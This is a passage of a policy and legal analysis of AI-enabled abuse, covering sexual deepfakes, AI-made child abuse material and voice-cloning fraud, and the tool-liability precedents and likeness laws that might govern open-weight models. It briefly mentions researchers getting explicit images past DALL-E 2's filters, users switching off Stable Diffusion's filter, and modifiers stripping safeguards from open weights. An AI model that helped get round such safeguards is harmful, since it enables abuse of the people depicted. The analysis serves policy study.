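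Most of these reports have little to do with open models. Of the 2025 reports, more than 145,000 concern users who uploaded an existing abuse file to a hosted AI service without a text prompt, to alter the file or engage with it in some other way. About 30,000 more concern attempts to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a prompt, and about 12,000 concern material that companies found in their training data. Only about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. More than 200,000 contain too little information to show how anyone used AI.

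A single company's reporting practices can also change the total considerably. An earlier version of the NCMEC page put the 2025 figure at 1.5 million reports, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on. The later version evidently leaves these out. A researcher who compared 67,000 with 1.5 million would have found a 22-fold increase, most of it due to Amazon's reports.

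NCMEC's figures therefore measure how much misuse companies notice on their own services and how readily they report it. People who run an open model at home are counted only if they upload the results somewhere or someone reports them. If offenders moved from hosted services to open models, the count could fall while abuse increased.

Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff examined files in CyberTipline reports and identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that sent the reports had labelled just over 11,000 as AI-generated. The staff also identified more than 275 children who were direct victims of AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender knew the child. NCMEC does not give the number of files for each year or the tools that produced them, so these figures show that the harm is real but not how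 much open releases contributed to it.

### Hosted tools with strong and weak controls

Two image generators from 2022 allow a rough comparison between hosted and open models. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted service in April, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August. Both could produce realistic pictures from a written prompt. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make intimate deepfakes of particular people on a large scale, although researchers did get some explicit images past its filters. Stable Diffusion soon became the main base for such deepfakes. In September 2022, a method called DreamBooth let people teach a model a person's face from three to five photographs, and others then built these methods into software that anyone could use.

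Other measures rose at about the same time. ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, reported that discussion threads about making intimate deepfakes of private individuals grew by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023. The sites of 34 providers of such images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, according to the research company Graphika.

But the two generators differed in more than whether their weights were open. OpenAI had removed explicit images from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, and suspended suspicious users. Stable Diffusion was trained on web images, some of them explicit, and its only technical barrier was a filter that users could switch off. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of open weights and weak safeguards, and cannot separate the two.

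Grok is an example of how a hosted tool with weak safeguards can be misused. People could use its image editor through X, where the results appeared in public. The misuse began in late December 2025. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted the peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour on 8 January 2026, according to the NBC News report that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

That number is close to the 8,029 AI-generated items that the IWF recorded in all of 2025, but the two are not comparable. The IWF counts material that analysts have judged criminal under UK law. Oh counted the output of one tool at its peak, and "sexualised" is a looser description that can include pictures of clothed adults. Counts also depend heavily on visibility, since Grok's images appeared publicly on X but nobody can count what people make with Wan or Flux at home.

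Grok had seemed less of a problem a few weeks earlier. Kamachee and colleagues measured its video generator on Reddit in November 2025, using the same method as for the open models. Grok accounted for 12.7 per cent of the discussion of explicit content, but its ratio was only 0.58, against 1.39 for Wan. The researchers calculated these ratios on a different scale from their main results, where Wan's is 2.54, but Wan ranks above Stable Video Diffusion on both. The later episode does not contradict the measurement, because it involved a different feature of Grok. It shows how quickly a popular hosted tool can overtake open ones when its operator relaxes the controls.

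This weakens the argument that large-scale abuse requires open weights. In January 2026, a person could undress a classmate in a photo without downloading a model, learning to use an adapter or owning a powerful computer. Grok was built into a large social network, which made this ability available to people who would never have looked for it. A law that pushed developers from open weights to hosted access without requiring controls on the hosted version could therefore fail to reduce abuse.

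X limited some sexual deepfakes after a public backlash, although Grok could still make such images. X could not have imposed even these partial restrictions on an open model already on private computers. The Grok episode is evidence that poor controls cause abuse in both open and hosted releases, and that they are easier to correct in hosted ones.

### Abuse before 2022 and the effect of one more release

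Intimate deepfakes existed before the models that now produce most of them. Skilled users had long made fakes with photo-editing software, and Kamachee and colleagues describe how AI tools that swapped faces or removed clothing became easier to find from 2017 onwards. These tools took more skill and time to use than current ones, and the results often looked false, but they still caused serious harm, particularly to women in the public eye.

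This abuse began before Stable Diffusion, so some of what followed the model's release would have happened without it. How much is unclear, because Kamachee and colleagues describe the older tools without giving volumes. Many of those tools were also open releases. Communities devoted to synthetic sexual content developed them and released them as open software, and GitHub hosted some of the best known. The face-swap period was therefore an earlier case of open release with weaker technology, and its abuse is not evidence that open release makes no difference.

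A related objection is that any duty would now come too late, because Wan, Flux and Stable Diffusion are already on private computers and a determined offender can keep using them after safer models are released. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it, pointing out that many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill who use what is easy to find. They also cite research showing that removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though people could still find pirated copies if they kept looking.

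The piracy comparison supports the general point that small obstacles deter casual users. It is less helpful for estimating the size of the effect, because a would-be pirate can buy the film instead, while someone who wants an intimate deepfake has no lawful substitute and may keep searching. It also concerns access to existing copies, so it is more relevant to duties on hosts than to duties on developers.

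The release of Flux is better evidence against the objection. When Flux appeared, Stable Diffusion had been available for two years and already had thousands of adapters depicting real people. Uploads of celebrity models still jumped, which suggests that the existing models had not satisfied demand. The later rise in abuse videos supports the same conclusion, since offenders moved to new open video models when better ones appeared. Old models remain in circulation, but offenders seem to want the higher quality that new releases provide. A duty on future developers could therefore still limit abuse, although it could not reduce it below what the present models allow.

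### Voice cloning and fraud

There is no comparable evidence for voice cloning, and the share of voice fraud that depends on open models is unknown. This is partly because fraudsters have always impersonated people. A caller who sobs and says little on a bad line can pass for a grandchild without any software. A rise in losses from impostor calls may come from cloned voices, more callers or better lists of telephone numbers.

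Complaints to the police cannot show on their own how open releases changed the amount of abuse. A victim who reports a scam call to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center can describe what the caller said, how much money she sent and that the voice sounded like her son's, but she cannot identify the program that produced the voice or be certain that a program was involved. Surveys that ask people whether they have received a cloned call have the same problem. They miss victims who never suspected a clone and include people who heard a human impostor and blamed AI.

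The few cases in which someone identifies the tool are unrepresentative. ElevenLabs could trace the fake Biden recording to an account, but the developer of an open model could not have done this. Most traced cases will therefore involve hosted services, even if most fraudsters use open models.

Hosted services are also a much better substitute for open models in voice cloning than in sexual imagery. A fraudster with no technical skill could have used one of the four products that did badly in the Consumer Reports test instead of an open model. If most fraudsters do this, withholding the weights of voice models will barely reduce fraud unless hosted services also improve their checks.

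Open releases may still have had some effect, because a careful criminal gang that makes thousands of calls can use an open model to avoid the records that hosted services keep. Open weights may therefore matter most to the organised offenders who cause the largest losses, though this is a reasonable guess rather than a measured result.

To provide better evidence, police could record which software they find on convicted fraudsters' computers, and banks and telephone companies could collect recordings of fraudulent calls. Researchers could compare the recordings with the output of known models to estimate how often fraudsters use each one. With several years of this data, they could check whether use of a particular open model rose after its release, and whether the total number of cloned calls also rose or fraudsters had only switched tools.

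The statistics also miss abuse of children's voices, because the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does not usually assess recordings without pictures. In March 2026, the IWF described a fully synthetic abuse video, found by its analysts, in which the child's voice was AI-generated.

### What each body of evidence can support

| Evidence | What it can support | What it would need to support more |
|---|---|---|
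| Adapters on Civitai | Open image models gave rise to a large public supply of adapters of real people, mostly women, and Flux probably enlarged it | Monthly totals for all uploads, and data on the images people made |
| Shares of explicit video content | A few developers, above all Alibaba, supply the open models that people use most for explicit video | Total volumes, and a direct measure of deepfakes |
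| IWF counts | Realistic AI videos of child abuse went from rare to common in 2025, probably with help from open models | A record of the tool behind each item |
| Report Remove | More British children are reporting sexual images that they believe are fake | Data on how many children know of the service |
| NCMEC reports | Companies report far more misuse of AI services than in 2023 | Annual counts of confirmed AI-made files, with their origin |
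| DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Grok | Weak safeguards lead to abuse in hosted and open models alike | Similar models that differ only in whether their weights are open |
| Voice fraud | Both hosted and open tools can clone a stranger's voice easily | Identification of the model behind a sample of fraudulent calls |

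## How earlier law treated tools with both lawful and harmful uses

Makers of video recorders, file-sharing programs and radio scanners also supplied products that some people would misuse without the makers seeing it. Courts and legislatures used several approaches to decide when these makers should be held responsible. Some rules depend on whether the tool has a substantial lawful use. Others depend on whether the supplier promoted the harmful use or built the tool mainly for it. A few laws prescribe how every device of a certain kind must work, regardless of its purpose.

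### Substantial lawful use as a defence

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because some owners used it to copy the studios' films from television. The studios sought damages and a ban on the machine, but nothing from the owners. The US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

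In Sony v. Universal (1984), the US Supreme Court majority borrowed the staple article doctrine from patent law. Under that doctrine, someone who knowingly sells a part that fits only a patented machine shares responsibility when the buyer infringes the patent, but someone who sells an ordinary article with other uses does not. Otherwise a patent owner could control trade in goods that the patent does not cover. The Court likewise held that a seller of copying equipment is not liable for buyers' infringements if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". This test favours sellers because it depends on what the equipment can do, and the Court did not require most recording to be lawful. It also declined to say how much lawful use is enough.

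The facts helped Sony. Surveys of several hundred owners found that most recorded programmes to watch once at a more convenient time, which the Court considered fair use. Sports leagues and religious broadcasters did not object to recording, and the two studios owned well under a tenth of what was on television, so a ban would have deprived other producers of viewers they wanted to keep. The studios admitted that the Betamax had not yet harmed them. Recorders stayed on sale, and the studios later earned large sums from films on cassette.

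### Promotion of the unlawful use

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. The programs used no central server, so neither company could see which files its users copied. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90 per cent of the files on one of the networks were copyrighted works. A federal appeals court still ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, because the programs had lawful uses and the companies did not know about specific infringements.

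The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *MGM Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). It held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that result. Lawyers call this inducement. Grokster and StreamCast had both pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had lost in court, and both earned more from advertising as copying increased. StreamCast's chief technology officer had written that the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued".

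Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and the Court counted this as further evidence of intent. But it added in a footnote that the lack of a filter would not be enough to establish liability without other evidence of intent, if the product had substantial lawful uses.

The defendants lost, but the ruling did not reduce the supply of file-sharing programs. According to *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (Giblin, 2012), the companies behind the five best-known programs had all lost in court and effectively left the market by 2005, but the number of available programs then grew rapidly. About ten million people were sharing files at any one time when copyright owners largely gave up suing the developers, according to Techdirt's *Why The Supreme Court's 'Grokster' Decision Led To More, Not Less*.

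In *How litigation only spurred on P2P file sharing*, Giblin explains that later developers responded to the inducement rule by avoiding any sign of encouraging infringement, including in their advertisements, and wrote programs that gave them no knowledge of, or control over, what users did. Giblin also argues that the law rested on assumptions about physical goods, such as that a tool capable of mass copying is expensive to make and that its maker wants a profit. Neither was true of a program that one person could write and give away.

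### Knowledge of misuse after *Cox*

American courts had also long held suppliers liable for continuing to help people whom they knew to be infringing. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the record labels sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts but closed only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury had awarded the labels $1 billion.

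All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright owner can show this intent by proving either that the provider induced infringement through specific acts, as in *Grokster*, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), describes the ruling as overturning decades of lower-court decisions.

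Copyright owners keep some other claims. Someone who profits directly from an infringement and could have stopped it is vicariously liable, and the Court did not review that rule. Suppliers also remain liable for their own copying. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that generative models differ from video recorders here because they memorise some of the works in their training data. If a model contains a copy of a work, its developer may have infringed directly, and the *Sony* defence has never protected direct infringers.

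Inducement claims against AI companies also continue. In August 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal told a California court that *Cox* does not prevent them from suing the image service Midjourney for intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had limited liability too much. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, under which a court can infer intent when someone acts despite being substantially certain of the result. Her example is a person who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone with it. Even this broader rule would probably not make the developer of an open model liable. Sotomayor relied on *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico sued gun makers whose weapons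 had reached drug cartels. The makers knew that some dealers sold to the cartels, but they sold through distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not shown that they knew which dealers were responsible. A developer of open weights knows just as little about individual offenders, though a host that receives a complaint about a particular adapter knows much more.

Sotomayor also warned that internet providers would no longer need the DMCA's protection, since they now risk little by ignoring notices. The ruling may weaken the threat that made X respond quickly to copyright notices in 2024, although a platform that stores infringing copies can still face direct and vicarious claims.

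In copyright law, *Cox* rejects a rule that would make a supplier liable for foreseeable misuse when reasonable protections are missing. The decision interprets the Copyright Act and does not stop Congress or a state from making suppliers of deepfake tools liable. Such a rule for open models would have to come from a statute or another branch of law.

### Tools for breaking digital locks

Legislatures have more often chosen a purpose test, which makes a supplier liable because of what the tool is designed, mainly useful or promoted for. The best-known American example is section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress also added through the DMCA. It protects technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. As set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* and *Copyright Law of the United States*, nobody may supply a tool that meets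 any one of these conditions:

- Someone designed or produced it primarily to circumvent the lock.
- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than circumvention.
- The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for circumvention and the supplier knows this.

Likeness statutes have since borrowed this test for tools that imitate people.

Section 1201 is much stricter than *Sony*. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and others published DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, and film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting it. A federal court in New York ruled in 2000 that lawful uses were no defence, because a tool can have many of them and still be designed primarily to break copy protection. The appeals court agreed in 2001 and rejected the magazine's free-speech argument. The injunction bound *2600*, but other people had already copied the program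 to sites around the world, and free software that decrypts DVDs is still easy to find. Lawsuits worked better against companies. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in shops, lost in court and closed in 2004.

The ban on supplying tools that break digital locks also restricted lawful users. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain people from the ban on breaking locks, such as teachers who need film clips for a class. But the exemption doesn't cover supplying tools, so a teacher may break the lock while nobody may lawfully sell her a program that does it. For locks that control copying instead of access, Congress banned only the tools, in order to preserve fair use, according to the treatise chapter *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. Users therefore keep their right to copy, but nobody may lawfully supply the tools they need to do it.

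Section 1201 has also left developers uncertain. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, an open-source program for downloading videos, after a request from the recording industry. It restored the program after hearing from developers and learning more about how the software worked, according to GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023).

Courts are still deciding whether YouTube's protection is the kind of lock section 1201 covers. The download service Yout lost on this point in 2022 and appealed (Van der Sar, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, 2025). Early in 2026, a judge allowed a similar claim over clips in YouTube reaction videos to proceed (Copyhype, *Friday's Endnotes*, 2026). In August, another judge let record companies add such a claim to their suit against the AI music company Suno (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint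 in UMG v Suno*, 2026).

### Devices for secret interception

Since 1968 a US statute, 18 U.S.C. 2512, has made it a crime to make, sell or possess a device while knowing or having reason to know that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The Senate committee behind the law gave examples such as a transmitter hidden in a martini olive. An ordinary microphone is lawful even though people can use it to eavesdrop, but advertising one for that purpose is a crime. The maximum sentence is five years.

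The law now applies to stalkerware, software that secretly copies messages, photographs and location data from someone else's phone or computer. Bryan Fleming, who ran pcTattletale, pleaded guilty in January 2026. He had marketed the product as a way to spy on spouses and others without their consent, according to The Record's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time*. A judge fined him $5,000. The previous conviction of a stalkerware maker, in 2014, ended with a $500,000 fine, according to CyberScoop.

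Two convictions in twelve years are very few for a product that is easy to buy online. SC Media's *Spyware maker avoids jail time in landmark case* reports that pcTattletale alone had more than 138,000 customers. It closed in 2024 because of a data breach. Investigators picked Fleming partly because he operated from the United States.

His advertising also made the case easier to prove. Software that lets a parent monitor a young child's phone can work much like software that lets a husband monitor his wife's, and a careful seller advertises only the parental use. The ban has burdened lawful users little because they can still buy monitoring tools, but for the same reason it has done little to keep such tools from abusers.

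### Hacking tools

Most cybercrime laws against hacking tools follow article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty. Countries that join it must criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer, if the person intends it to be used for such an offence. The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a program met this test. They also refused to cover every program that a criminal might use. The article exempts authorised security testing and lets countries opt out of most of its requirements.

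Section 3A of the UK Computer Misuse Act, which came into force in 2008, makes it an offence to make or supply a program intending that someone use it for a computer crime, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" for that purpose. The program need not be designed for crime. Security professionals objected that administrators and intruders use the same network scanners and password testers. To address this concern, guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool is widely used for lawful purposes and sold through legitimate channels.

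In practice, police have used the offence against people with paying customers. Adam Mudd was a teenager when he built a service that flooded websites with traffic until they failed, and customers used it for about 1.7 million attacks. In 2017 a court sentenced him to two years for this and related offences, and an appeal court later reduced the sentence to 21 months. Security tools such as Metasploit, which criminals also use, remain free to download.

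Germany's version caused more disruption. After its parliament passed a broad offence in 2007, some researchers took their tools offline or moved them to foreign sites. Researchers had to wait until 2009 for the Federal Constitutional Court to find that the offence did not cover programs with both lawful and criminal uses.

### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added controls on systems for creating, delivering and communicating with intrusion software, and on technology for developing it. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections to take data or run outside instructions. They wanted to restrict companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

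Export controls on intrusion software also affected lawful security research. To convince a company that its product has a flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits the flaw and sends it across a border. When the US government published a draft rule in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it would need thousands of licences, and Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the controls. In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had set the controls, exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States did not bring its own rule into force until 2022.

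Authorities have sometimes enforced the controls against established companies. Italy withdrew the spyware maker Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. But the controls depend on how strictly each government grants licences. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed exports by NSO Group, whose spyware governments used against journalists.

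The members also exempted software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction. A model released with open weights would normally fall under a similar exemption, so a control of this kind could encourage developers to publish.

### Required designs

Congress took a more direct approach to radio scanners, which hobbyists use to search for police transmissions. Early mobile phones sent calls without encryption, so anyone with a suitable scanner could listen. In 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to refuse approval to scanners that could receive the cellular bands or that users could "readily" alter to do so. Manufacturers and importers had to comply from April 1994.

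Scanners already in people's homes remained lawful, and hobbyists found that a small change to the circuit let some new models receive cellular calls. In December 1996 a Florida couple used a scanner to record a conference call between Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, and other Republican leaders. Each pleaded guilty and paid a $500 fine. The FCC tightened its rules in 1999, requiring manufacturers to make the tuning circuits inaccessible and to filter out cellular signals. The restrictions blocked only frequencies that hobbyists had no right to listen to. Eavesdropping on cellular calls with scanners ended mainly because phone companies moved to encrypted digital networks.

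Another part of section 1201 prescribes the design of video recorders. Since April 2000, new analogue recorders sold in the United States have had to respond to Macrovision, a copy-control signal named after its developer, which makes copies of commercial cassettes unwatchable. Congress preserved the result in *Sony* by forbidding use of the signal to block the recording of ordinary broadcasts. People got round the control with older recorders or with boxes that removed the signal. In 2006 a federal court ordered the manufacturer Sima Products to stop selling such boxes, but by then DVDs and computers had made the rule largely irrelevant. The signal also prevented owners from backing up their cassettes, and it distorted the picture for some who connected a DVD player to the television through a video recorder.

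Banknote detection relies more on voluntary cooperation than on law. A group of central banks supplies detection software to manufacturers of copiers, printers and image software. Many colour copiers refuse to reproduce a banknote, and users discovered in early 2004 that Adobe had built similar detection into Photoshop. Photoshop's detection also blocked lawful work, since US rules allow colour illustrations of banknotes if they are one-sided and clearly larger or smaller than real notes. Free image editors such as GIMP have no such detection.

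These measures did not prevent a rise in home-made counterfeits. According to the Secret Service, almost 60 per cent of the fake dollars recovered in the United States in 2013 came from inkjet or laser printers, up from less than 1 per cent in 1995. Printers became much cheaper and better in those years, so banknote detectors may still have stopped many casual attempts. Detection was feasible because banknotes are known objects and central banks can print a marker on them. A developer can similarly block a list of famous faces or voices, but nothing marks the face of a private person who has not agreed to be copied.

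### How far the precedents fit open weights

| Precedent | Closest open release | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| *Sony* | A general image or video generator | The studios had suffered no actual harm, while victims of intimate deepfakes have |
| *Grokster* | A model whose publisher promotes it for undressing or impersonating people | Most developers' promotion stresses lawful uses |
| *Cox* | A model whose developer knows of widespread misuse | Cox could disconnect a customer, but a developer cannot withdraw a downloaded model |
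| Section 1201 and 18 U.S.C. 2512 | An undressing model | Voice-cloning and face-swap models copy consenting and non-consenting people in the same way |
| Hacking-tool offences | A cloning model whose publisher expects fraudsters to use it | Mudd had paying customers, while a developer may never learn who downloaded a model |
| Wassenaar controls | A model that a company licenses privately to foreign customers | Publication normally removes software from control |
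| Required designs | A model with safeguards trained into its weights | A manufacturer had to change each device, but a modifier can change a model once for everybody |

General base models fit *Sony* best. They have many lawful uses, so a purpose test would rarely apply to them. An adapter trained on photographs of a real person is closer to the unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur* that the Court distinguished from the Betamax in *Sony*. The film's producer had supplied the protected work itself, not just a machine for copying it, and the adapter's maker has likewise supplied the person's likeness. Voice-cloning and face-swap models are harder to classify. They are made to copy a person's voice or face, which is lawful if the person agrees, but no one can tell from a model's design whether the person has agreed.

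Free copying makes every duty harder to enforce than it was for hardware. A scanner had to pass through a factory and often through customs, where officials could stop it. Gorwa and Veale describe a 2019 app that turned photographs of women into nudes. Its model was based on a general image-conversion system from the University of California, Berkeley. Other people made copycat versions, reverse-engineered the model and put it on GitHub, which took it down.

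Giblin's point about the cost of making tools applies less to image and video models than to file-sharing programs. One person can make an adapter cheaply, but training a competitive base model still takes more money and computing power than most individuals have. Base models therefore have few developers, often identifiable companies like the makers of video recorders, and a duty on them has a better chance of reducing supply than the suits against file-sharing developers had. This advantage is weaker for voice-cloning models, which are usually smaller and cheaper to train.

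The most serious difference between scanners and open-weight models is that the models are easier to alter. Congress barred scanners that users could readily alter to receive the forbidden bands. But each owner had to modify his own scanner or find someone who would, and most people did not bother. With open weights, one skilled person can remove a safeguard and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. A rule against models that users can "readily" alter would therefore have to consider what the most capable modifiers can do, a much more demanding standard than the FCC applied to scanners.

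## Liability for tools made to copy a particular person

Congress could still create the kind of supplier liability that *Cox* removed from copyright law, and the NO FAKES Act would do so for a narrow group of tools. The bill would let people sue anyone who supplies a tool made to copy them, as well as anyone who publishes the resulting replica. Tennessee has had a similar rule since 2024, and some newer laws apply a purpose test to tools for undressing people in photographs or making child abuse images.

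### The tool clause in the NO FAKES Act

The clause is section 2(c)(2)(B) of S. 4591, in the text that the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee reported in June 2026. It applies to anyone who distributes a product or service or otherwise makes it available to the public. The wording closely follows section 1201, the ban on tools for breaking digital locks, and the supplier is liable if any one of these conditions is true:

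- The main purpose of the design is to produce digital replicas of a "specifically identified individual" without authorisation.
- The product has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from producing such replicas.
- The supplier promotes the product as designed to produce such replicas, or knowingly acts in concert with someone who does.

The words "specifically identified individual" appear in all three conditions and limit the clause more than any of its other words. Someone who trains an adapter on one singer's recordings has chosen the singer in advance, but the developer of a general voice-cloning model has not identified anyone, because the model copies whichever voice the user supplies.

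The text does not specify who has to identify the individual, or when. A claimant could argue that a user identifies a specific person each time she uploads a recording, and that the developer built the model to copy that person. This reading is weak because it would cover every cloning and face-swap tool, so the bill's protection for general tools would apply to almost nobody. The sponsors could have prevented the argument by limiting liability to suppliers who had identified the person before releasing the tool.

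Authorisation can come from the individual, a rights holder, or the law. The country singer Randy Travis lost most of his ability to sing after a stroke and has since released new music with an AI version of his voice. The opening statement at *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a U.S. Senate hearing on an earlier version of the bill, presented his case as a good use of AI. A tool that copies only Travis is lawful if he agrees to it, but an identical tool made by a stranger without asking him would meet the design condition.

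The condition on commercial use would matter when a supplier claims an innocent purpose that its customers do not share. For example, a company might offer a model of a named actor "for research" while nearly all its paying customers use it for fake endorsements. The condition is harder to apply to free releases, because it is unclear what counts as commercially significant when nobody pays.

As introduced in May 2026, the bill would require an individual who supplied a prohibited tool to pay at least $5,000 per tool, and a company that was not an online service to pay at least $25,000. A claimant could instead recover her actual losses plus the supplier's profits if these were higher. At $5,000 per model, the Civitai user who had uploaded 975 celebrity models could have owed almost $4.9 million if everyone depicted had sued and won. Successful claimants would also recover lawyers' fees,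 which would make it easier for people without a record company's backing to sue. A notice that the tool was unauthorised would be no defence, so the disclaimers that often accompany free models would not protect their publishers.

### Knowledge and the protection for general tools

A developer who publishes a model is liable under the clause only if she actually knows that it is a prohibited tool, or deliberately avoids finding out. The knowledge must concern the tool's purpose, so a developer who reads every week that fraudsters are using her general voice model is still not liable, because those reports do not turn the model into a tool for copying a specifically identified person. But someone who uploads an adapter under a singer's name can hardly claim not to know what it is for.

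Sites that carry other people's uploads are liable for a prohibited tool only after receiving a valid notice or a court order, unless they deliberately avoid receiving one. This protection does not cover a site whose primary function is to distribute such tools, because such a site is not an online service under the bill.

The bill also excludes from liability any supplier, other than an online service, that removes a prohibited tool as soon as it can after learning about it. A supplier that removes open weights is therefore no longer liable, even though copies continue to circulate.

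The safe harbour in section 2(d)(1)(A) covers every product that does not meet the three conditions. Making such a product available does not by itself make the supplier liable, directly or secondarily, for replicas that users publish. This is similar to the result in *Sony*, but a supplier would not need to prove that the product has substantial lawful uses. The protection applies only to claims under the NO FAKES Act, so state-law claims could continue.

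### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect on 1 July 2024. It added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses, and it made suppliers liable for any algorithm, software or other technology "the primary purpose or function of which" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* points out that the Act does not define this phrase. Violations can lead to a civil suit or a misdemeanour prosecution.

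The word "function" may make the Tennessee Act's clause wider than the federal bill, because it is harder for a developer to dispute what a tool does than what it is for, and a voice-cloning model produces copies of people's voices. The Act also has no safe harbour for general tools.

The clause's scope depends largely on whose voice the tool must produce. Dickinson Wright quotes the clause as covering "an individual's photograph, voice, or likeness", which could describe almost any cloning model. Other summaries have "a particular" individual's, which would limit the clause to tools aimed at a specific person. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, took the wider view, reading the clause as aimed at whoever is responsible for an AI model or platform that lets users create audio. According to Proskauer (2024), the governor spoke of "personalized generative AI cloning models and services"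 that let users impersonate others. His description fits the narrower view better, because a general model becomes personalised only when a user adds a voice.

No court appears to have applied the clause to the maker of a tool. The first major case under the Act, which Johnny Cash's estate brought against Coca-Cola in November 2025, does not involve AI. The estate alleges that an advertising agency hired a tribute singer to sound as close to Cash as possible (Bloomberg Law, *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice*, 2025). Coca-Cola denies the claims (American Songwriter).

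A case against the AI music company Suno comes closer. In August 2026 the musicians Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in a federal court in Massachusetts. They allege that Suno trained its system to recognise musicians by name, so that a user who types only a name receives a song, a description and a picture that call that musician to mind. Their main argument is that Suno is responsible for this capability whatever users do, because the company designed it into the system before any user typed a prompt.

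The musicians' claims against Suno rest mainly on laws against the commercial use of someone's identity, not on the Tennessee tool clause. The complaint mentions the clause only when discussing class certification, where the musicians' lawyers list its primary-purpose and knowledge requirements among the elements that could make claims hard to try together. Their caution is understandable because Suno's users can ask for songs in any style, so it would be difficult to prove that the system's primary purpose is to imitate Jason Isbell. Suno rejects the claims and says it blocks the names of specific artists, but the musicians allege that its filters are inconsistent. No court had ruled on any of this when Mehta described the case in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians' Identities*.

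The NO FAKES Act would leave the Tennessee law in place. The bill would override future state laws on digital replicas but preserve those that existed on 2 January 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2026). A developer whose model has users in Tennessee would therefore have to consider both tests.

### Nudification tools and child abuse generators

Lawmakers have applied purpose tests more readily to sexual material, because a tool built to undress people without their consent has few lawful uses to protect. California's 2025 law AB 621 covers services whose primary purpose is to create sexually explicit deepfakes, and companies that keep supplying such a service after receiving evidence of what it does. This adds legal pressure on the kind of supplier whose withdrawal closed the best-known celebrity deepfake site.

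Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 applies a purpose test to generators of child sexual abuse images. It covers programs and electronic files made or adapted for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. If an offender fine-tunes a general open model on abuse material, the resulting adapter falls under the offence even though the base model does not. The offence also covers possession, so police can charge a person who keeps such a file on a private computer and never shares it. Under the NO FAKES bill, by contrast, a tool's maker is liable only for making it available to the public. Tennessee passed a comparable criminal law in 2025 against software specifically designed to create child abuse material.

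A ban on possessing or adapting such tools could also cover people who test models for safety. In November 2025, the British government responded to this problem by proposing to let authorised testers, including developers and child-protection organisations, check whether a model can produce abuse images.

The British government also announced a ban on creating and supplying nudification tools in December 2025, and the misuse of Grok weeks later made the matter more urgent. But a ban of this kind is poorly suited to Grok's image editor, because xAI had built a general tool for altering photographs, and undressing people was one of the things users could make it do. A test based on a tool's purpose works against an app that advertises undressing, but not against a general editor whose operator has not blocked that use.

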